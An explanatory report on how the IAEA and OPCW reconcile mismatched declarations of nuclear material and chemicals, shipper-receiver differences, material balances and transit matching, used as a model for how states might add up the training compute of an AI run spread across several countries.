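# Reconciling mismatched cross-border declarations: nuclear and chemical arms control as a model for totalling AI training compute

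## Why one training run could produce several partial declarations

When one state ships nuclear material or a controlled chemical to another, both report the transfer to an international arms-control body, whose staff check whether the figures agree. Some proposals for controlling artificial intelligence would require a related kind of bookkeeping. Suppose states agreed that nobody may use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train a single AI model, and a company then trained one in data centres in three countries. The first country reports 5 × 10^24 operations, the second 4 × 10^24 and the third 3 × 10^24. Each figure is below the limit, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is 20% over it.

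Two states report the same quantity when a shipment crosses between them, so if the exporter writes 100 kg and the importer writes 92 kg, anyone holding both reports can see that something is wrong. The three computing figures, however, describe different pieces of work, so they need not match. If an official in the second country mistakenly wrote 1.5 × 10^24 instead of 4 × 10^24, the total would drop to 9.5 × 10^24, just inside the limit, and no one could detect the error from the other two reports.

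### What the limit would apply to

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. To train it, developers repeatedly feed it data, measure its errors and adjust the numbers slightly. A training run is this process from start to finish. The number of arithmetic operations used to train the model is its training compute, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is an amount, like the tonnes of a chemical that a factory makes in a year. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a computer can work, regardless of how its owner uses it.

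According to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations would occupy 16,000 chips for a week, and the first country's share in the example would occupy 8,000. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which the draft places near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 operations. The draft also sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, the further training of an existing model, so what counts as "one run" depends partly on how an agreement is drafted.

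*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that startups have already trained models on chips on different continents. A host state is a state where some of a run's computing takes place, and the run total is the run's training compute summed over all host states. The limit in the example applies to the run total, which no host state can observe by itself. A government can demand figures from data centres on its own territory but usually not from those abroad, so it can vouch for only part of the run total.

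Domestic law can require a company to report the total compute for a training run. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to help define which models pose systemic risk, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, and a developer whose own total crosses it has to notify the European Commission. Rival governments would probably also want figures they could check country by country. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments play a major part in AI development and that well-resourced states may try to defeat the checks. On those assumptions, other governments should trust a company's total about as much as they trust its government's word.

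### How the IAEA and the OPCW get their figures

A declaration is a state's formal report to an international body of material, activity or computing work under its jurisdiction. The body's permanent staff, called the secretariat, receive and compare the declarations. Writers on AI use the word "declaration" more loosely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. It divides verification into checking that declared computing complies with the rules and checking that there is no undeclared computing. Adding up declarations helps with the first task but does very little for the second, because the total leaves out any computing that no state has reported.

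The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. For most countries, its authority rests on two documents. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, called safeguards, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. Each of these states then signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which sets out what the state must record and report and what inspectors may see. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another proposed agreement on superintelligence, cites this arrangement as a reason to keep numbers out of a main treaty text, because under the NPT each country settled the specifics of inspection with the IAEA. Under its agreement, each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports changes to them, including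 what it sends abroad and what it receives.

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, which include the United States and China, to accept safeguards. They have instead made voluntary agreements with the IAEA, with narrower obligations. The nuclear precedent is therefore weakest for the United States and China, and a compute limit could hardly work without full reports from both.

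The chemical system treats its members more alike. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons. The United States and China are both members, and the reporting rules are in the Convention and its annexes rather than in separately negotiated agreements with each country. Many chemicals that can be used in weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. The Convention sorts the chemicals it names into three lists, called schedules. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, the requirements are stricter for chemicals that pose a greater risk.

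Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as ricin, that have been used as weapons or easily could be, and that have few peaceful uses. No state may produce more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in a year or hold more than one tonne at any time. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and water-based inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses widely. Phosgene, once a chemical weapon, is now used to make plastics, and triethanolamine, an ingredient of shampoo, can be made into nitrogen mustard. Every year, governments collect figures from their companies and send them to the OPCW's secretariat. These figures include aggregate national data, which are a state's yearly totals for each scheduled chemical, with imports and exports by partner country.

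The one-tonne ceiling is the closest thing in the schedules to a compute limit, since a state may have to add up several facilities' production to know whether it has complied. However, the ceiling applies to each state separately, so the OPCW does not have to add one country's Schedule 1 production to another's to check compliance. Checking a training run's total against a compute limit does require adding figures from different countries.

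*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the OPCW supports its members' peaceful chemistry and that the IAEA does the same for nuclear energy, and suggests that similar benefits might attract states to an AI agreement. It also notes that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Details of a training run are commercially sensitive too, so a declaration that required many of them could meet the same resistance.

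### Three settings

Reporting systems like this depend on three settings, which are easy to confuse because all three can be amounts of the same thing.

The declaration threshold is the quantity above which a state must report. For example, under the OPCW's rules for organic chemicals outside the schedules, a state must declare a plant site that makes more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals a year in total, or that includes a plant making more than 30 tonnes a year of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Even with these cut-offs, states have declared thousands of plant sites.

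A discrepancy threshold is the size of mismatch between two reports above which the secretariat asks for an explanation. A small gap may mean very little, because scales are imperfect and clerks make mistakes. If an exporter declares 500 tonnes of a chemical and the importer declares 480, the secretariat does nothing under a 30-tonne threshold but writes to both governments under a 10-tonne one. The threshold should be high enough that staff don't spend their time on rounding errors, but low enough that they ask about real losses.

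The inspection trigger is the condition under which the body may send inspectors to a site, and it is separate from both thresholds. A mismatch may be part of that condition, but a plant can also qualify for inspection because of what it makes and how much, even if all its declared figures match everyone else's. A state can also be required to explain a mismatch to the secretariat without having to admit inspectors.

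For AI, all three would be in addition to the limit itself, and the gap between the limit and the declaration threshold would matter a lot. If both were 10^25, none of the three countries in the example would have to report anything, and the secretariat would have nothing to add up. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in eight existing proposals and separates strict thresholds, above which training is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Three of the proposals give both figures for total training compute, and in each the regulated threshold is a hundredth of the strict one. With a limit of 10^25, the same ratio would start oversight at 10^23, far below any of the three parts in the example. Those thresholds apply to a whole run, however, so negotiators would still have to decide how large a part of a run must be before its host state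 has to declare it.

A discrepancy threshold is harder to apply to training compute. The first country's 5 × 10^24 appears in only one declaration, so the secretariat has no second figure to compare it with. It would first need an independent estimate of the same work. Baker and colleagues discuss one possible source, sensors such as power meters in data centres, though the analysis they rely on still has unsolved technical problems.

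### No international compute limit is in force

As of early December 2026, no international limit on training compute is in force. Presidents Trump and Xi ended a two-day summit in Washington in September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House did announce a regular dialogue with China and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The announced outcomes Berkowitz lists include no cap on training and no duty to report it.

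Other governments have called for slightly more. Twenty-two leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published the same month. They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The thresholds mentioned in the call concern model capabilities, and it gives no figure for compute. Neither the American nor the Chinese president was on the published list of signatories. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a split between the two that leaves little room for a binding limit soon.

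The 10^25 FLOP threshold in the example is thus a proposed one, and proposals vary widely. Of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, four name no threshold. The other four would prohibit training above 10^24, 10^25 or, in two cases, 10^27 FLOP, so the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a threshold that would trigger audits rather than a ban. Under its proposal, a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

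Even if the count is correct, the limit may be wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the criticism that the European threshold is "structurally obsolete" because more efficient training now lets developers get strong models from far less compute. Baker and colleagues make the related point that even a robust check that a model used fewer than some number of operations would not establish that the rule deals with the danger. Any agreement would probably have to revise its limit over time, and the declaration threshold along with it.

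Borrowing from arms control is a well-established idea. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to monitor and harmonise national rules, which could include reports on how data centres are used. Versions of the "IAEA for AI" differ, according to an article in Lawfare, and some would have the agency monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Scher and Thiergart address the accounting more directly. In their scheme, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets others verify it, and then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a prohibited run.

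All of this is still a proposal, and no international secretariat collects declarations of training compute or has had to reconcile them. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification approaches they surveyed needed years of research first, although inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips at once if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly concluded in April 2026 that the mechanisms best suited to checking a treaty mostly still need research or are speculative, while those ready for use have limited value for a treaty. Evidence of how secretariats handle figures that do not agree still has to come from declarations of nuclear material and chemicals.

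## Shipper-receiver differences at nuclear plants

When one nuclear plant sends uranium to another and both weigh it, the two results rarely agree exactly, even if nobody has lost or stolen anything. The IAEA's accounting rules include a separate entry for the difference, and there are standard statistical tests for deciding whether it is too large to be measurement error.

The rules come from INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for its safeguards agreements under the NPT. Paragraph 114, reproduced in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), defines a shipper-receiver difference as the gap between the quantity that the shipper has "stated" for a batch of nuclear material and the quantity "measured at the receiving material balance area". Accountants subtract the receiver's figure from the shipper's, so a positive difference is an apparent loss. In the glossary's example, the shipper's value for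 a drum of uranium dioxide is 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, so the difference is 5 kg.

A material balance area is a plant, or part of one, where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves and inventory what is inside. A batch is a portion of material described by a single set of measurements, such as one cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants send to fuel factories.

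### One batch, from the shipper's scale to the receiver's books

An appendix to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) lists the steps a fuel factory takes when it receives a cylinder. Suppose the shipper's papers put the uranium in it at 100.00 kg. (Real cylinders hold much more, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier.)

Before the cylinder moves, the factory informs its national authority, which notifies the IAEA. When the cylinder arrives, staff weigh it and find that it contains 99.70 kg of uranium. They calculate the difference from the shipper's figure, 0.30 kg, and decide whether to accept the cylinder or send it back. If they accept it, they move it to the feed store and enter it in the factory's ledger.

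The factory's next report has two entries for this cylinder. The first is a receipt of 100.00 kg, because the IAEA's reporting format requires receivers to use the shipper's figure. The second is a shipper-receiver difference of 0.30 kg, which makes the IAEA's account match the factory's books. The second entry is dated when the factory determined the difference, which may be after the cylinder arrived. The national authority finalises the report and must submit it within 30 days of the end of the month.

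With two entries, both plants report the same figure for the transfer, which helps the IAEA pair shipments with receipts, and the disagreement stays on record. A single receipt of 99.70 kg would be simpler but would lose both advantages. The model agreement also distinguishes adjustments from corrections. A correction fixes an identified mistake or replaces a figure with a better measurement, and it must refer to the entry it changes. A shipper-receiver difference is an adjustment, because at this stage nobody knows whether either plant has made a mistake.

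Some receivers do not measure the material they receive. According to the handbook, most reactor fuel stays on the books at the shipper's values, so differences do not normally arise at power reactors. A zero difference there shows only that the operator copied the shipper's figure.

Partial copying is harder to spot. Reports to the IAEA include a code for whether a plant made its own measurements or relied on someone else's. But a plant that weighs a batch and copies the enrichment (the share of the uranium that is uranium-235) from the shipper's papers still uses the code for "measured". Both plants' figures for uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for reactors and weapons, then depend on the same enrichment measurement, so comparing them cannot reveal an error in it.

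### Keeping shipping errors out of the plant's balance

From time to time, a plant's staff take a physical inventory and compare it with the books. The gap is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added since, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. If MUF is positive, the plant has less material than its book inventory.

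The handbook has accountants adjust the book inventory for shipper-receiver differences before they make this comparison. With that step written out, the equation becomes:

MUF = (PB + X − Y − SRD) − PE

SRD is the sum of the shipper-receiver differences on everything the plant received during the period.

Suppose the factory starts with 500.00 kg of uranium, records the cylinder at the shipper's figure of 100.00 kg, and ships out 80.00 kg of fuel. At the end, staff find 519.70 kg. Without the adjustment, the book inventory would be 520.00 kg, and 0.30 kg would seem to be missing from the factory. Subtracting the 0.30 kg shipper-receiver difference lowers the book inventory to 519.70 kg, so MUF is zero. If staff had found only 519.50 kg, MUF would be 0.20 kg, and they would have to look for the cause inside the factory.

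MUF should be zero at a plant that handles countable items, such as a reactor with its fuel assemblies, and any other result points to a problem. At plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, the IAEA expects some MUF because every measurement has some error. Its glossary lists the expected error in closing a balance as 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. These figures date from the 1970s. On a balance of 100 tonnes, 0.3% is 300 kg, a thousand times the gap in the example.

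This is one reason the handbook suggests dividing a fuel factory into three material balance areas: a feed store, the process and a product store. Shipper-receiver differences then stay in the feed store's account. The balance for the process also becomes more sensitive, because it no longer includes the large stocks in the two stores.

### Random and systematic error

Whether 0.30 kg is a lot depends on the measurement error, which can be random or systematic. Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. If someone weighs the same cylinder five times, the scatter in the readings is random error. Systematic error stays the same across measurements, so averaging does not reduce it. If a technician calibrates a scale against a standard weight that is slightly off, every later reading will be off in the same direction.

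Laboratories state both random and systematic errors as standard deviations. When errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of measurements fall within one standard deviation of the true value and about 95% within two. Independent errors partly cancel out, so their combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. A random error of 0.05% and a systematic error of 0.05% combine to about 0.07%, not 0.10%.

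The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the errors that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve under normal conditions. The range is very wide:

| Measurement | Random | Systematic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing on a load-cell platform scale, up to 15 tonnes | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
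| Sampling low-enriched uranium hexafluoride for uranium content | 0.05% | not yet defined | – |
| Uranium content by gravimetry (weighing a pure compound) | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| Uranium content by titration (a chemical reaction) | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| Enrichment of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, hand-held gamma detector | 6% | 3% | 6.7% |
| Sampling dirty uranium scrap | 10% | not yet defined | – |

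To find how much uranium a cylinder holds, a plant has to weigh it, take a sample and analyse the sample. Combining the targets for a platform scale, sampling and gravimetry gives about 0.11%, or about 0.17% if titration replaces gravimetry.

The targets are based on a database that the IAEA has kept for more than 30 years. It pairs plant operators' figures with inspectors' measurements of the same material. IAEA analysts estimate the errors from these pairs, and outside experts review the estimates. The IAEA describes the targets as goals, not regulatory requirements, although the model agreement calls for plants' measurement systems to meet the latest international standards or be of equal quality.

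At an expert meeting on the 2010 edition, some participants objected to listing random and systematic errors separately, since laboratories following the standard guide report a single total uncertainty for each result. Safeguards evaluators replied that they need both components when they add up many measurements, as anyone totalling a training run's compute would also have to do. The experts compromised by adding a column for the total uncertainty.

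### Testing one shipment

Suppose the shipper's error is 0.10% and the receiver's is 0.12%, both close to what the targets imply. On this cylinder, that is 0.10 kg for the shipper and 0.12 kg for the receiver. The combined standard deviation is:

√(0.10² + 0.12²) = 0.156 kg

The 0.30 kg gap is therefore about 1.9 combined standard deviations.

*Uncertain to Unambiguous* (Coleman 2023), a guide to these calculations from the nuclear fuel company Westinghouse, sets the "limit of error" at twice the combined standard deviation. Here the limit is 0.31 kg, so the cylinder narrowly passes. If both plants have estimated their errors correctly and nothing else has gone wrong, about one cylinder in 18 would show a gap at least as large as this one's.

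Receivers do not always know the shipper's error. Coleman suggests that they assume it is the same as their own if the two plants use similar equipment. The limit would then be 0.34 kg.

The calculation assumes that measurement error is the only source of the difference. This assumption is often false, and the test is useful because it can detect when it is. Clerical mistakes, unmeasured losses and theft are not in the error estimate, so they tend to push a difference over the limit. A failed test means that measurement error alone is an unlikely explanation.

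Judging a shipper-receiver difference depends on honest error estimates. Coleman warns that a plant that overestimates its errors may eventually find material it did not know it had lost, while one that underestimates them will search for material it never had. Overestimation is more worrying for an inspector, because a plant that wanted to hide a loss could claim that its scales were less accurate than they are. Inspectors can compare such a claim with the target values.

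Even with perfect estimates, about 5% of honest shipments exceed a two-standard-deviation limit. A factory that received 200 batches a year would have about nine false alarms to explain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with this by adding a minimum quantity. Its rule for plants that handle material "of low strategic significance", including the low-enriched uranium in commercial fuel, is Section 74.31 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to Coleman, these plants must resolve a shipper-receiver difference if it is statistically significant and exceeds 500 grams of uranium-235. The test applies to whole shipments, or to individual batches where the IAEA requires it.

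Section 74.31 was still in force on 13 August 2026, according to *Special Nuclear Material of Low Strategic Significance* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Its wording could change because the NRC is revising many of its rules. The Health Physics Society (HPS, 2026) lists Part 74 among the parts that a proposed rule on licensing microreactors would affect.

The 500-gram minimum allows differences well above the statistical limit in small shipments. If the uranium in the example is 4% uranium-235, the missing 0.30 kg contains only 12 grams of uranium-235. With the same measurement errors, and ignoring any error in the enrichment, the statistical limit reaches 500 grams only for shipments of about 4 tonnes of uranium. In a one-tonne shipment, the receiver could measure 1.2% less uranium-235 than the shipper stated, four times the statistical limit, without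 triggering the rule.

Plants may hold themselves to a stricter standard. Coleman writes that differences in single batches rarely exceed 500 grams, and that it is good practice to investigate any batch outside the limit of error, putting the most effort into the largest risks. American plants must also pursue a confirmed loss of any size and notify the NRC.

The IAEA leaves the equivalent decisions to each country. Its handbook advises the national authority to set the limits and specify what a plant must do when a difference exceeds them. Any significant difference should be investigated, and in extreme cases the state must inform the IAEA and send it a special report. For most differences, then, the receiving plant's staff and their national regulator ask the first questions, not the IAEA's secretariat.

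### Ten shipments in a row

Now suppose nine more cylinders arrive, each with the same stated and measured weights as the first. All of them pass the test individually, but the differences add up to 3.00 kg.

If the errors were random, some cylinders should have come out heavy and others light. The standard deviation of a sum of ten independent differences is √10 (about 3.2) times that of one difference, or 0.49 kg. The total of 3.00 kg is about six standard deviations from zero. Random error would produce a total that extreme roughly once in a billion tries, so something must be biasing the differences in the same direction.

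The cause may well be innocent, such as a shipper's scale that reads 0.3% high, but a thief who takes 0.30 kg from every cylinder would produce the same effect. Coleman observes that small biases between plants are normal and that a cumulative difference almost never comes to zero. The practical question is how large a bias to tolerate.

Coleman treats two ways of setting the limit for a series of shipments as equivalent, but they give different answers when some of the error is systematic. The first adds up the squared standard deviations of the individual batches, as if their errors were independent, which gives the 0.49 kg above. The second treats the whole series as one large shipment, so systematic error grows in proportion to the total. If systematic error accounts for half of each cylinder's squared standard deviation, the combined standard deviation for ten cylinders is 1.16 kg, and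 the total difference is 2.6 standard deviations from zero. If all the error is systematic, the combined standard deviation is 1.56 kg, and the difference over ten cylinders is no more suspicious than the difference for one, at 1.9 standard deviations from zero.

The first method is better for detecting a bias. The second shows whether the bias is larger than the plants' known calibration errors can explain. In the example there is almost certainly a bias, and unless nearly all the error is systematic, it is larger than those calibration errors can explain.

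A plant can then narrow down the cause. Coleman recommends charting the running total with limits that widen as shipments accumulate, and keeping separate charts for net weight, total uranium and uranium-235. If the net weights agree but the uranium-235 figures drift apart, the scale is probably fine and the problem is more likely in the laboratory. Charting each supplier separately shows whether one of them is responsible.

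These charts are only as reliable as the receiver's own measurements. If a receiver checks the weight but accepts the shipper's laboratory results, any bias in those results enters the receiver's accounts, and the receiver cannot detect it. Coleman therefore recommends choosing at least 15 batches at random in each accounting period and analysing multiple samples from each.

### Which plant is wrong

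A significant difference probably has a cause other than random error, but it does not show which figure is wrong or whether the material is missing. The material balances at the two plants can, in principle, help answer those questions. The table gives four explanations for a 0.30 kg difference and the MUF that each would produce if every other measurement were exact.

| What happened | Shipper's MUF | Shipper-receiver difference | Receiver's MUF |
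|---|---|---|---|
| The shipper's scale read 0.30 kg too high | −0.30 kg | +0.30 kg | 0 |
| The receiver's scale read 0.30 kg too low | 0 | +0.30 kg | −0.30 kg |
| Someone removed 0.30 kg in transit | 0 | +0.30 kg | 0 |
| The shipper secretly kept 0.30 kg and declared it as sent | 0 | +0.30 kg | 0 |

A faulty scale leaves evidence, because one plant ends up with 0.30 kg more than its books show. Coleman gives a similar example, in which a factory's scale for incoming cylinders is biased but its scale for finished fuel rods is not. The factory would then have material unaccounted for even though nothing was missing, and the trend in shipper-receiver differences might be the only reason to suspect the cylinder scale.

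The last two rows are identical, so inspectors cannot tell from the accounts whether the material was stolen on the road or never sent. The table is also of little practical use for a single cylinder, because 0.30 kg would be well within the error on either plant's balance. A third measurement is more helpful. IAEA inspectors can take their own samples, or they can ask a plant's laboratory to measure a standard whose value the inspectors already know.

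A small difference does not prove that nothing is missing, either. If a thief took 0.10 kg from each cylinder, about one cylinder in 11 would fail the two-standard-deviation test, compared with one in 22 without theft. After ten cylinders, 1.00 kg would be gone. If half of the squared error is systematic and the plant treats the series as one large shipment, the limit for ten cylinders is 2.3 kg, so the theft would probably go unnoticed. Measuring more cylinders would not help, because each one raises the limit by at least 0.22 kg but adds only 0.10 kg to the theft. To detect the theft, the plants would have to reduce their systematic error, for example with better calibration standards.

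The burden of proof can also be reversed. For plants outside the United States, Coleman suggests agreeing on a quantity that would matter if it went missing, and holding each shipment until measurements show that any loss is smaller. If the agreed quantity were 0.50 kg, the plant would subtract two combined standard deviations, or 0.31 kg, and accept only differences below 0.19 kg. The example cylinder, with a difference of 0.30 kg, passes the usual test but fails this one. Measurement error could explain the whole difference, but it also means that the plant cannot rule out a loss of 0.50 kg.

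## How the IAEA matches exports with imports

When a cylinder of nuclear material moves between plants in different countries, the IAEA's secretariat has to establish that both plants' reports describe the same cylinder before anyone can judge whether their measurements agree. It does this by transit matching, which means pairing each reported shipment with a reported receipt. This is record-keeping work, and most of the problems that arise are clerical errors.

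### From two reports to one match

Suppose a plant in Canada ships a cylinder of uranium to a plant in Japan. Each country sends the IAEA an inventory change report, a monthly list of what entered and left its material balance areas. Canada's report lists the cylinder as a foreign shipment, and Japan's lists it as a foreign receipt.

*Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares* (1986), by Nardi, then head of the section that processed the IAEA's safeguards data, explains that each line of a report to the IAEA gave the type of change, the batch, the quantity and the date. For a shipment within a country, the line also named the material balance area receiving the batch. For a foreign shipment, the exporter had to name only the destination country, so the IAEA had less information for matching the export with an import.

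The IAEA loads the reports into a database and checks that they are valid. Its software then lists every foreign shipment and searches for a matching receipt from the destination country. The search stays open until the software finds a receipt and marks the shipment as matched. The criteria are strict (for example, the two batch names must be identical), so a false match is very unlikely, but the software also misses many true ones.

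Staff deal with the remaining shipments by hand. They can see, for example, that a receipt with an unfamiliar batch name has the right weight and a plausible date. The IAEA handles tiny shipments, such as samples weighing a few milligrams, separately so that they do not delay the important ones.

If a shipment is still unmatched, the IAEA tells both governments. Every quarter it sends the importing state an "import communication", a list of the shipments that other states have reported sending there. Every six months it sends the exporting state a statement of its transfers, including those still unconfirmed. The two governments can then ask their plants what happened.

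If that fails too, the IAEA questions the state further and may send inspectors, according to *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019). The IAEA also considers unresolved transfers in its wider evaluation of each state. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) says that staff must address all discrepancies appropriately before they can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

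### Most foreign transfers need a person

Nardi gives the results for the early 1980s, as they stood at the end of May 1986:

| Year | Foreign shipment records | Matched by machine | Matched by hand | Still open | Machine share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19,600 | 2,995 | 16,309 | 296 | 15% |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 2,824 | 17,116 | 176 | 14% |
| 1984 | 20,295 | 5,474 | 14,568 | 253 | 27% |
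| 1985 | 20,670 | 5,416 | 13,390 | 1,864 | 26% |
| 1986, to May | 3,533 | 720 | 943 | 1,870 | 20% |

The software did badly on its own, but software and staff together eventually matched 98% to 99% of the records for 1982 to 1984. The records still unmatched from before the last quarter of 1985 involved far less than a "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive.

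More than half of the 1986 records were still open, mainly because the receipts had not arrived yet. Material spends time at sea, and the receiver's report can come up to two months after the material arrives. An open transfer is therefore weak evidence of a problem after a month but much stronger after three years.

Thirty years later, the volume was much larger. In February 2016, Oak Ridge National Laboratory hosted officials from the US, Canada, Japan, the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, to discuss transit matching. The resulting study, *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow et al., 2016), put the IAEA's workload at about 900,000 transactions a year, including some 500,000 transfers. Software could match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones, almost the same share as in 1984 and 1985.

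The study gives no separate totals for domestic and foreign transfers. In Nardi's time, about 9% of all recorded inventory changes were foreign transfers. If that share still held in 2016, there were about 81,000 foreign transfers a year, and staff had to match about 61,000 of them by hand. Only about 21,000 of the other 419,000 transfers would have needed manual matching. On those assumptions, foreign transfers made up a sixth of all transfers but about three-quarters of the manual work.

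The most recent match rates found are from 2019, when Frazar and colleagues repeated the 95% and 25% from an early 2017 study, so the rates are about ten years old. The figures for volume are slightly newer. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) lists 877,373 inventory change reports in 2018 and 778,615 in 2019. These numbers are close to the Oak Ridge figure for transactions, so the IAEA is presumably counting individual entries, not monthly documents. The IAEA finished modernising its safeguards software in 2018, which may have raised or lowered the match rates.

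### Why the receiver books the shipper's figures

Like the fuel factory in the earlier example, the Japanese plant records the cylinder at the shipper's weight and enters any shipper-receiver difference separately. The benefit for matching is easier to see when several similar cylinders travel together.

Suppose the shipper sends three cylinders with stated weights of 99.80, 100.00 and 100.10 kg, and the receiver's scale reads 0.30 kg low. The receiver would measure 99.50, 99.70 and 99.80 kg. If it reported those weights, software looking for equal figures would pair the receiver's third cylinder with the shipper's first and find no match for the other two. A tolerance of 0.30 kg would not solve the problem, because two of the three measured weights would then fit more than one stated weight.

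If the receiver copies the shipper's weights, all three pairs agree exactly. Copying the batch names too would identify the cylinders even if all three had the same stated weight. The receiver can still rename or split a batch in a later entry.

The IAEA matches export and import reports to establish whether they describe the same shipment. It checks separately whether the measurements agree, by evaluating shipper-receiver differences and the plants' material balances, so a shipment can match even if it went through a plant with a faulty scale. In 2019 the IAEA produced 210 such evaluations. It found evidence of bias, poor measurements or poor accounting at 21 material balance areas, but no sign that anyone had diverted declared material.

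Anyone totalling the compute used in an AI training run would also have to answer the first question, because a secretariat can add three host states' declarations only if it knows they concern the same run. The developer could name the run, and each host state could copy that name into its declaration, as receivers are supposed to copy the shipper's batch name. The secretariat would then know which figures to add, but not whether they were right.

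### Who is responsible for a cylinder at sea

The Canadian plant removes the cylinder from its inventory when it ships it, and the Japanese plant adds it on arrival, so the cylinder is in neither plant's inventory for perhaps weeks. Paragraphs 91 to 97 of INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, ensure that some state is responsible for it during that time.

Under paragraph 91, the exporting state remains responsible for the cylinder until the importing state takes over, which must happen no later than the cylinder's arrival at its destination. Within that limit, the two states choose the handover point. It could be, for example, when a crane loads the cylinder onto a ship in Vancouver or when the cylinder reaches the factory gate in Japan.

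One state's responsibility begins when the other's ends, so exactly one of them is responsible at any time. A third country does not become responsible just because the cylinder crosses its territory or travels on a ship flying its flag. Without that exception, three states might be responsible for a cylinder on a Panamanian ship in Indonesian waters.

The next paragraphs give the IAEA a chance to check the material itself. Paragraph 92 requires the exporting state to notify the IAEA of any planned export of more than one "effective kilogram", normally at least two weeks before the plant prepares the material for shipping. The notice must include the point at which the importer will take responsibility and the likely date.

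An effective kilogram is a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A 100 kg cylinder of uranium enriched to 4% therefore counts as 100 × 0.04² = 0.16 effective kilograms, and 625 kg of that uranium equals one effective kilogram.

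An exporter cannot avoid giving notice by splitting a large shipment into small ones. Paragraph 92 adds together shipments to the same country within three months, so seven of these cylinders, which total 1.12 effective kilograms, would require notice even if they travelled separately. An agreement on training compute would need a similar rule, because otherwise a developer could split a run into parts that each fell below the declaration threshold.

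Under paragraph 93, the notice allows inspectors to identify the material, verify its quantity if possible, and seal it before it leaves. Paragraphs 95 and 96 set similar rules for imports. The importing state must notify the IAEA as early as it can, and no later than the day it takes responsibility for the material, so that inspectors can be there when the plant unpacks it. The IAEA may not delay either the shipment or the unpacking. If inspectors can't attend, the material moves without them and the IAEA has only the two reports.

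Two further rules deal with transfers that the ordinary reports may not cover. If the importing state will not place the material under IAEA safeguards, paragraph 94 requires the exporting state to arrange for the importer to confirm the transfer to the IAEA within three months of accepting responsibility for the material. Paragraph 97 requires a state to file a special report if unusual circumstances, including a significant delay in transit, lead it to believe that material is or may be missing.

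### Why matches fail

Batch names were the main obstacle for the software in the 1980s. Receivers often did not know the shipper's name for a batch, or used their own because it suited their operations. The IAEA had brought in consultants in 1981, who stressed the need for states to agree on how to identify batches, and a second group reviewed progress in 1984. The problem remained in 2015, when Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg reported in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and* … that the IAEA encouraged receivers to give the shipper's batch name alongside their own, with mixed success.

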